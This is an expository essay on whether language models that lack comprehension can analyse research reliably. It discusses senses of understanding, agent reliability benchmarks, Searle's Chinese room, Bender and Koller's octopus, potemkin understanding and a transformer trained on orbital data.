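# Can language models that lack comprehension be reliable in research analysis?

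## Comprehension, reliability and the argument that connects them

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Scientists use these models to write code, label documents, search the literature, fit statistical models and work on proofs. Much of this work is analysis-intensive, meaning that the result depends on a chain of judgements about data, texts or arguments. The models' prose reads like a competent expert's whether or not the content is right. Many philosophers and scientists hold that the models don't understand what they write. Others disagree, and according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field remains "deeply divided" over the question.

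Even if a language model does not understand the research it analyzes, showing that its analysis is unreliable takes a further argument. How good that argument is depends on what "understand" and "reliable" mean.

### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adjusts a token's vector using the tokens before it, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The final layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A separate rule then picks one, the program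 adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, engineers adjust the network's parameters on a very large body of text to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later training adjusts the same parameters again. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Reasoning training gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which improves its results on logic problems. After training, the parameters stay fixed, so the model does not learn from ordinary use.

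It is accurate to call a language model a next-token predictor, but Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this settles little about the system people use. A model can run as an agent that repeatedly takes actions, such as running code, and reads the results before it continues. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a model to genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without the tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Each call to the model was still next-token prediction. A claim about what "the model" understands or gets right therefore has to specify whether it covers the bare network, the network with its tools, or the network together with the person who prompts it.

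### Four senses of comprehension

The word "understanding" has no agreed definition either. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing accounts by whether they locate understanding in a system's history, abilities, internal structure or experience. This gives four senses of comprehension, and a system can comprehend in one sense but not in another.

Comprehension can mean connecting words to things in the world. The psychologist Stevan Harnad called the difficulty of making this connection the symbol-grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary only gets from symbols to more symbols. Some philosophers reply that a model's word "strawberry" does connect to strawberries, through the people who had eaten them and wrote the training texts. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite view,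 that a model inherits the structure that human contact with the world has left in language but has no capacity for such contact itself. Searle's Chinese room and other thought experiments about meaning are part of this dispute.

Comprehension can also mean what Lin calls functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. A student who can define a standard error but computes the wrong one whenever the study design changes lacks this kind of understanding.

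Comprehension can also mean grasping why something is so. A person with this grasp knows how the parts of a thing depend on one another and can work out what would happen if one of them were different. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from accuracy using two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured falls and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt² and gets only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Despite its lower score, only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. LOOK-UP cannot return an answer for a time that is missing from its table.

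The last kind is conscious understanding, the experience of seeing the point. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding ever requires it. People's feeling of having understood something is a poor guide to whether they have.

These senses matter to the quality of an analysis in different degrees. Correct use across new cases matters directly, since a fresh dataset is a new case. Knowing why a method works can support correct use, because it gives an analyst some chance of noticing when the method's assumptions fail. A missing connection to the world matters if it leads to mistakes, and sometimes it seems to. Keller and Eisenmann describe a psychological test in which a person finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, an early model, still answered as if the label would fool the person. Pi and colleagues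 later found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the text spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see, so more text made up for much of the missing connection.

Consciousness is the hardest to connect with quality. If two systems produce the same regression table and the same correct interpretation of it, the table is no better because one of them is conscious. Consciousness may matter for material about experience, such as interviews with bereaved people. Even there, as Chen and colleagues note, experience might be needed only to build the right internal model, and the analysis would then rely on that model.

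### What reliability means

A method is reliable to the extent that it gives correct results across a stated class of tasks, including on repeated runs and under changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to measure this for agents. It uses four dimensions of reliability taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

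- Consistency: the agent behaves the same way when someone runs it again under the same conditions.
- Robustness: performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rewords the instruction.
- Predictability: the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and is higher for its successes than for its failures.
- Safety: when the agent does fail, the harm is limited.

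These dimensions leave out accuracy, as the measure of consistent outcomes shows. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the overall figure is the average over tasks. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds in 60% of runs on each task. The measures therefore have to be used alongside accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

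They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks: GAIA, which involves web browsing and work with files, and a cleaned version of τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent tried each task five times, and then again with reworded instructions and deliberate faults. The main finding is that capability improved greatly over those two years while reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration, the match between confidence and success, improved noticeably. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when the request was reworded.

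Neither set of tasks is research analysis, and stronger models have appeared since, so the result does not carry over directly. Rabanser and colleagues address an objection of principle, which is that a model that is always right is automatically reliable, so improving capability will eventually make models reliable. They accept that perfect accuracy would guarantee reliability, but deny that the argument helps with models that still make mistakes. Of two models with the same accuracy, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on a different set each time.

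### Long chains and repeated runs

Small error rates add up over a long analysis. Suppose a piece of work has 20 steps, each 98% reliable. The chance that every step is right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

or about two in three. To bring the whole chain to 95%, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that an error at one step makes an error at the next neither more nor less likely. It also assumes that one wrong step ruins the result and that nobody catches it on the way.

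Real agents can do better or worse than they would if errors were independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long sequences of dependent requests to software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when given them one at a time. Independence would then predict about 35% success over 20 segments, but the observed rate was 72.7%. The gap arises partly because the grading did not check every intermediate step of a chain, and partly because an agent that handles the early segments of a task tends to handle the later ones. One error can also make another more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in repeated runs of one set of tasks, a step off the usual path was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next step would stray too.

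Giving a model a correct value partway through a long task helps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tested a model on chains of 48 dependent steps. When the researchers gave it the second half as a separate task, starting from the true value at step 24, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. This works only if someone knows the true value, which calls for an external check, a test of the output that does not depend on trusting the model that produced it.

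If a model succeeds in 60% of runs, the chance of at least one success in four runs is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%, and the chance that all four succeed is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Researchers call the first quantity pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of runs. The 97% is useful only if something, such as a proof checker, can identify a successful run. A reader who sees one analysis and cannot test it has a 60% chance of having a good one, and because all four runs succeed only 13% of the time, a rerun may well disagree.

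Both figures again assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same 60% chance, whatever the task. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which ran models eight times on each of a set of audit tasks, shows how inaccurate these assumptions can be.

| Model | One run succeeds | All four succeed, if independent | All four succeed, observed | All eight succeed, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 23% | 50% | 44% |
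| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 4% | 18% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 1% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 1% | 19% | 18% |

Successes and failures cluster by task. Claude Opus 5.5 gets some tasks right nearly every time and others almost never. It therefore succeeds in all four runs more often than it would if runs were independent, and in at least one of the four less often (84%, against a predicted 99%). Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (the last two rows) have similar success rates on a single run, but Gemini succeeds mostly on the same tasks each time, while Kimi's successes are scattered across tasks.

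Clustering also limits what reruns can reveal, because agreement between runs is weak evidence of a correct answer when a model repeats its mistakes. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) covers analytical tasks with several stages. In one class of these tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next.

### The argument from comprehension to reliability

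The sceptic's case can now take an exact form.

1. Language models do not comprehend the material they analyse.
2. Reliable analysis of new cases requires comprehension of the material.
3. So language models are not reliable in the analysis of new cases.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "comprehend" means the same thing in each, but its meaning can easily shift between them. If comprehension is conscious understanding, premise 1 has wide support, but it is hard to see why sound statistics should require an inner experience. If it is correct use across new cases, premise 2 is close to true by definition, but premise 1 then comes close to asserting the conclusion, and only tests of the models can support it. If it is the connection of words to things, someone has to show that the missing connection causes errors in the analysis at hand. The argument is most interesting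 if comprehension means a grasp of why something is so, because each premise is then a substantial claim that could be false.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give the best defence of premise 2 in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, but a model can earn such a score partly through shortcuts that fail on an unusual case. The doctor could look instead at the model's record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the causes of this disease, which she is trying to find out. Only something that persists from the old cases to the new one can justify her trust, so she has to ask whether the process that produced the answer tracks causes, holds up under variation and gives answers that are consistent with one another. Queloz and Beckmann argue that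 this amounts to asking whether the model understands, even if she avoids the word. A researcher with an odd dataset is in much the same position.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a companion paper by the two philosophers, explains why people look for understanding in each other. Nobody can watch a colleague handle every possible case, so people test for understanding with a few questions and take it as a sign that the colleague will also be competent in new cases. Understanding is therefore good evidence of reliability in people, but this leaves open whether a machine could be reliable some other way. The doctor's predicament also depends on her having no independent way to test the diagnosis. If a laboratory test could confirm it, she would have much less need to know how the model arrived at it.

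One way to resist the argument is to deny premise 1 and hold that models do comprehend, at least in part and for some tasks. Queloz and Beckmann themselves do this, citing evidence of mechanisms inside the networks. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also thinks such systems often achieve a systematic understanding, though one that falls short of the scientific ideal. Another way is to deny premise 2 and hold that analysis can be reliable without comprehension, because the track record is good enough or because an external check catches the errors. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, have a general reason to find this attractive. Cases of machine analysis, from computer-checked proofs to the reading of interviews, test both premises.

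## The octopus and the Chinese room: can text alone give meaning?

Much of the case that a machine can handle language without comprehending it rests on two thought experiments. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagined an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable. People often cite the two together, but they differ on whether a system without understanding would make mistakes, which matters for research.

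### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle was responding to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could infer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this, because the programmers had supplied general information about restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it.

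Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the characters by shape and choosing which ones to send back. He does not know that the first batch is background information, the second a story and the third a set of questions, or that the characters he sends back are answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still does not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he did, so he concludes that it does not understand the stories either.

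Searle concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, for intentionality, the property that makes a thought be about something. Contrary to the argument's reputation, he accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines that think. He considers it an empirical question whether some other material could do the same.

The best-known objection is the systems reply. It grants that the man does not understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored characters does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Some defenders respond that his head would now hold two systems, one for English and one for Chinese, and that only the English one does not know what the stories are about. Searle thinks this begs the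 question, because the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. However, his own argument has a similar gap. Much goes on in a person's head without the person knowing about it, so the man's failure to understand Chinese does not prove that nothing in him understands it.

Searle's argument gives no reason to expect errors, because he assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. In another of his examples, a computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals?" prints "4" without knowing that "4" means 4, and the answer is still correct. He remarks that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, but a simulated addition does produce the sum, which is all that someone doing arithmetic needs. Anyone who accepts Searle's argument therefore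 has a reason to deny that language models comprehend their material, but also a counterexample to the idea that reliable work requires comprehension.

A weakness of the counterexample is that Searle stipulates the room's reliability. The room's rules work because capable programmers wrote them, presumably with help from people who know Chinese, so every good answer depends on somebody's comprehension. A language model follows rules that training produced from text, not rules that anyone wrote, and Searle's story gives no way to tell whether such rules will work on a new case.

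### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a long-standing critic of Searle, argued that it is common in nature for competence to arise without a designer who understands it. He called this "competence without comprehension" and developed the idea in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). Natural selection produced wings and eyes, although no designer understood flight or optics. Termites build elaborate mounds, although no termite has a plan. Alan Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic by following simple steps without knowing what arithmetic is.

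Dennett also disagreed with Searle about what comprehension is. He thought it comes in degrees and consists of many smaller competences, so a system could acquire it bit by bit.

This kind of competence depends on the conditions that shaped it. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by crawling towards the brighter horizon, but the lights of a road behind the beach can lead them inland. If a language model's competence is like the turtles', its record on familiar analyses is good evidence of how it will perform on similar ones, but weak evidence of how it will handle a dataset with an unfamiliar feature.

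### The octopus

Bender and Koller are linguists who wrote when the leading language models were BERT and GPT-2, both tiny by later standards. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and communicative intent, the purpose that a speaker has in saying something, and this purpose concerns something outside language. In symbols,

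M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains a pair (*e*, *i*) whenever expression *e* can be used to evoke intent *i*. To understand *e* is to recover *i*. "Open the window!" pairs with a wish about an actual window. A body of text contains the expressions without the intents, so a system that learns from text alone never sees a single pair. Bender and Koller conclude that such a system cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

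Their story puts two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It handles small talk well, because those replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do after similar messages. A accepts this because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

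Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus's replies must eventually go wrong, because people constantly have new things to say about a changing world and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Searle's room passes every test, but Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive one. If they are right, researchers have reason to worry, because a new dataset is much like a message that A has never sent before.

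*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the octopus's failure by its inability to connect words to circumstances it cannot observe. But B, who is on another island, cannot observe the bear either and receives the same words as the octopus. B's advantage is a lifetime's knowledge of sticks, animals and injuries, so the forecast depends on how much of that knowledge people have written down. Two islanders' telegrams would contain very little of it, but the training text of a modern language model includes survival manuals, physics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks.

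A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. The phrase began as a warning against mistaking fluency for understanding, but many people now use it for a stronger claim that experiments can test, that language models can only recombine surface patterns and are incapable of abstraction.

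### How a model's words could have meaning

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue for conceptual role theory, the view that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. They reject the assumption that meaning comes from the objects a word picks out. "Perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machine can exist. People would still recognise a postage stamp if it were made of glass, consisted of a barcode or were larger than a house, because what makes it a stamp is its connection with payment, letters and delivery. Most people who use the equation *f* = *ma* reason well with mass despite having little idea what it ultimately is. Text contains a great deal of information about the relations between concepts, since people who had those concepts wrote it.

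Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for those colours, then asked for the codes of other colour names. The model did well, which suggests that it had learned from text roughly how colours relate to one another and needed only a few fixed points to connect those relations to the codes. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, warn against reading too much into this result. It is easy to find some mapping that preserves structure between two sets of things, so a matching structure does not make a network's internal states be about colours. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even theories that base meaning on a word's role in inference require some contact with the world. Piantadosi and Hill concede part of this, and treat reference as one aspect of a word's role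 that matters for some concepts and not for others. If so, the lack of contact with the world should matter less for algebra or statistical theory than for field notes on the smell of a soil sample.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can be connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their statements about it still refer to it because a chain of testimony leads back to people who have handled it. They argue that a language model is another link in such a chain. They add a second condition, that the model's internal states must count as right or wrong according to facts about the world. Training a model to predict the next token does not meet this condition, because a falsehood that people often repeat can be a good prediction. Training on human feedback can meet it if the raters reward answers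 for being true. They claim that a model's internal states can refer to things, but not that the model understands anything.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that feedback training makes this difference, because it adjusts a model's outputs without much changing how the model represents language. Earlier GPT models showed similar abilities with words without this training. The disagreement matters less for reliability than it may seem. If reference depends partly on a system's history, two networks with identical parameters could differ in whether their words refer to anything but would still give the same answers with the same probabilities.

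Searle had already rejected a seemingly more direct solution, adding cameras and other sensors. In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Searle responds that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more squiggles. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that Harnad has since extended his example of the Chinese–Chinese dictionary to images. Training on images amounts to adding pictures to the dictionary, but the model receives these as statistical codes too, so it is no closer to the things themselves.

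Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that images are not enough for reference. They imagine a model that learns from recordings of everything people see, hear and do over a lifetime, but still only predicts the next piece of a recording. They expect this model to speak more convincingly than a text-only model, because the recordings carry far more information about how the world works. That extra information is useful to a researcher who wants fewer mistakes, whether or not it gives the model's words a meaning.

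Tools make a similar difference. Bender and Koller describe a model that has read every well-formed Java program on the code-sharing site GitHub but has never seen one run. They call it absurd to expect this model to work out a program's output. An agent that runs its own code and reads the result has the information this model lacks. Bender and Koller accept that a system with data of this kind could learn some meaning, so their argument doesn't apply to every system that contains a language model.

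Experts have not agreed on any of these accounts. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, language processing researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Testing the octopus forecast

Bender and Koller tested their prediction by putting GPT-2 in the octopus's place. When they gave it A's plea about the bear, one completion was advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was only the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". They also had it complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

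Later models contradicted the forecast about arithmetic. Keller and Eisenmann note that GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, could already solve written mathematics problems like those in school exams. In 2025, language models performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. Current models also give sensible advice about bears, but this is now a poor test because their training text probably includes the octopus paper and years of discussion about it.

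The strongest of these systems are not pure language models in Bender and Koller's sense, because their developers also trained them on feedback and on problems with checkable answers, and many can run code or process images. A defender of the octopus argument can fairly say that these systems succeed because they learn from more than form. A better test is to give a new kind of problem to a model that has learned only by predicting text.

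Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, came close to running that test. They described invented languages to five models, one of them a version of Llama with no training beyond text prediction. The languages combined rare features with features that no known language has, and the prompts contained rules but no examples. Following familiar word patterns would therefore often have produced the wrong output, and a model could do well only by using the content of the rules. They collected 50 outputs from each model for each rule. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The Llama trained only on text prediction also shifted its output towards what the rules required, but more weakly, and all the models still tended to drift towards ordinary-looking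 text.

Zimmerman and colleagues present this as proof that some abstraction exists, but explicitly not as evidence of human-like understanding. Even so, it undermines Bender and Koller's assumption in the octopus argument that a system without meaning could handle new messages only by memorising replies to them. A model that follows the rules of a language it has never encountered is doing something other than recalling memorised replies. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) similarly considers the parrot metaphor outdated for models trained to reason, but maintains that their speech differs in kind from human speech. *Agentic Large Language Models* also rejects the metaphor, citing evidence from inside the networks, but finds it no more accurate to describe the models as minds that understand.

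It is also unclear what counts as form. Bender and Koller acknowledge that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. They treat these tests as partial grounding, which goes beyond form. But ordinary text is full of similar material, such as worked sums, captions, recipes and reports of what happened when somebody tried something. If this material counts as grounding, real training text was never pure form, and the argument does not apply to the models people use. Otherwise, models have learned from form what Bender and Koller argued they could not.

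These results do not refute the claim about meaning. If meaning is by definition a relation to something outside language, no number of correct answers can show that a model has grasped it. But under the same definition, the claim does not imply that the model's answers will be wrong. Bender and Koller come close to accepting this when they discuss systems that had begun to translate after training on separate texts in each language, with no paired translations. They write that if these systems ever became as accurate as conventional ones, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding either language. They therefore allow that one demanding kind of work with texts might be reliable without comprehension.

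A weaker form of the forecast still has support. Models should make more mistakes when an answer depends on something people rarely write down, and GPT-3.5's trouble with the transparent popcorn bag fits this pattern. Data analysis often depends on such facts. Suppose interviewers in one district skipped the last page of a questionnaire on hot afternoons and filled it in later from memory. A human analyst who has never been there would not know this either, but one who has done fieldwork may find the answers suspiciously tidy and telephone the survey team. A model that has only the data file can flag the answers as suspicious if people have written about such lapses, but it cannot find out what happened without someone to ask.

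## Tests for comprehension: explanations, orbits and internal circuits

Bender and Koller predicted that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose a system that had learned only the form of language. In search of such tests, some researchers have asked models to explain a concept and then use it. Others have taught a network a second task that should be easy for anyone who has grasped the law behind the first, or looked inside the network for the computation that produces its answers. Some of these tests are more useful than others to someone who wants a sound analysis, because a system can reach its answers very differently from a human and still be right.

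### Correct definitions, wrong uses

A few questions are usually enough to test whether a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, a student who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state this idea formally. Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives a string the value 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The interpretations that people can hold form a limited set *F*ₕ, which contains *f*\* and the usual misunderstandings. A keystone is a smallest set of questions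 *S* for which the following holds:

if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore understands the concept. The same does not follow for a language model that can hold an interpretation outside *F*ₕ, because it could agree with *f*\* on every keystone question and differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend, and each question that the model then gets wrong is a potemkin.

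If models have such interpretations, exams written for people show less about models than about students. A model's score on some exam questions still predicts its score on similar ones. But a student with a high mark in statistics can probably also use statistics in a project, and we can't infer the same about a model from that mark.

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model first defined a concept, and this definition served as the keystone. The model then had to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

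The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, but the reported potemkin rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would correspond to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

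A second, automated procedure starts with a question from a standard benchmark. If a model gets it right, the model writes related questions, answers them, and grades the answers in a separate query. In one example, Claude was asked how two people are related if they share great-grandparents but have different grandparents, and it correctly chose second cousins. It then wrote a question in which someone at a family reunion says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers," and answered that the two people were third cousins. When asked to grade that answer, Claude rejected it.

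The answer was right. The children of two brothers are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, like the two people at the reunion, are third cousins. Claude had chosen the right definition and applied the concept correctly, but it made a mistake in the grading. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as a potemkin too, because a grader who understood the concept would have accepted the answer. In this procedure the potemkin rate was 0.62, again after doubling, so about 31% of the grades differed from the expected grade. The researchers regard the rate as a lower bound, since the procedure misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it.

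The framework makes no allowance for slips. It treats an interpretation as a fixed function, but people who can define a Nash equilibrium still make mistakes when looking for one. Mancoridis and colleagues checked the difficulty of their tasks only by pointing to failures that a person who understood the concept would not make. Without an error rate for people on the same tasks, nobody can tell how many of the models' errors are slips rather than failures of comprehension.

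Some tasks were also hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept. One asked for a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no change can help one player without hurting another, and could also require every number in the table to be different. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 22%, but each figure comes from at most nine answers. For the psychological biases, the correct classification of a Reddit post was the majority view of three psychologists, so an answer marked wrong may be a defensible minority opinion.

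Another objection is that a definition is too weak a test of understanding, since teachers also want to see a student apply the idea. The researchers therefore required several correct classifications as well as the definition, which improved the results only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

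They also asked models to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept and then to classify what they had produced. On a scale where 0 means a model's classifications always matched what it had meant to produce and 1 means they matched no more often than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, scored 0.04. But it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, so its answers were consistent with one another but not reliably right.

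These rates come from models that developers have since replaced, so they may not hold for current systems. Whatever the current rates are, asking a model to explain a statistical method is a poor way to find out whether it will apply the method correctly.

### Explanations that do not guide action

The same gap appears in simple arithmetic. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 called 9.11 larger than 9.9 and calculated the difference as 0.21. When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, the model gave a correct procedure and correctly compared the same two numbers as an example. Zhang counts a good explanation as comprehension, and so reverses Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". If comprehension instead means correct use across new cases, the model did not comprehend decimals.

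Zhang attributes the gap to how language models work. A token's vector reflects all the contexts in which the token occurs, and 9.11 is also a software version that comes after 9.9. GPT-4o made the same mistake and cited version numbers to justify it. Zhang also argues that the layers that process each token's vector can only approximate exact arithmetic, and that training on next-token prediction does nothing to make a model follow the procedures it describes. If Zhang is right, larger models of the same type will have the same problem.

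The argument concerns models without tools or extended reasoning. Zhang cites a proof that a transformer, the type of network used in language models, can solve a larger class of problems if it writes out intermediate steps. For example, it can work out 23 × 17 as 230 + 161. Zhang regards such methods as workarounds that do not fix the underlying defect. Even if that is so, a workaround is good enough for a researcher if it produces a correct table, and an agent can compare two decimals with one line of code. Code helps less with a rule such as "do not control for a consequence of the treatment", because the hard part is noticing that the rule applies.

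Correct action can also come with a wrong explanation. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared two kinds of engineering work. In compiler optimisation, the model chooses settings for the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and much of what determines the speed of the result is hidden from view. In hyperparameter tuning, it chooses settings for training a machine-learning system, and the available measurements reveal much more about the causes of success and failure. Chacón Sartori defines the difference as

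gap = 1 − *I*(*O*; *C*) / *H*(*C*),

where *C* stands for the true causes and *O* for what the model can observe. *H*(*C*) is the uncertainty about the causes, and *I*(*O*; *C*) is the part of it that the observations remove. The gap is 0 if the observations settle the causes and 1 if they carry no information about them.

In compiler optimisation, the model's actions succeeded more often than its explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. In hyperparameter tuning, its actions succeeded less often than its explanations were correct, by 30 points, because it often diagnosed a problem correctly and then failed to fix it. The two gaps differ by 61 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91. The two kinds of work also differ in more than what the model can observe, and Chacón Sartori does not claim that observability caused the reversal. The explanations were coherent in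 both cases, so a reader could not have used their coherence to tell which were true or which actions had worked.

How much a wrong explanation matters depends on what the researcher wants to publish. If the result is that certain settings make a program run faster, researchers can confirm it by timing the program, even if the model gave the wrong reason for the speedup. But in a paper about why the program runs faster, a wrong explanation would make the result itself wrong.

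### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to much else besides. The force between the sun and a planet is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Someone who has only Kepler's ellipses can predict where Mars will be next month, but cannot calculate how strongly the sun pulls on it.

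In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also arrives at Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters from scratch on 10 million simulated sequences of positions in different solar systems, with no ordinary text. On solar systems outside the training data, its squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

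Vafa and colleagues then examined how the network extrapolates from a little new data. Under Newton's laws, a planet's motion depends on a state made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network's predictions depend on that state, it should quickly learn other quantities that are simple functions of the state. The researchers created 100 small datasets of such quantities and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

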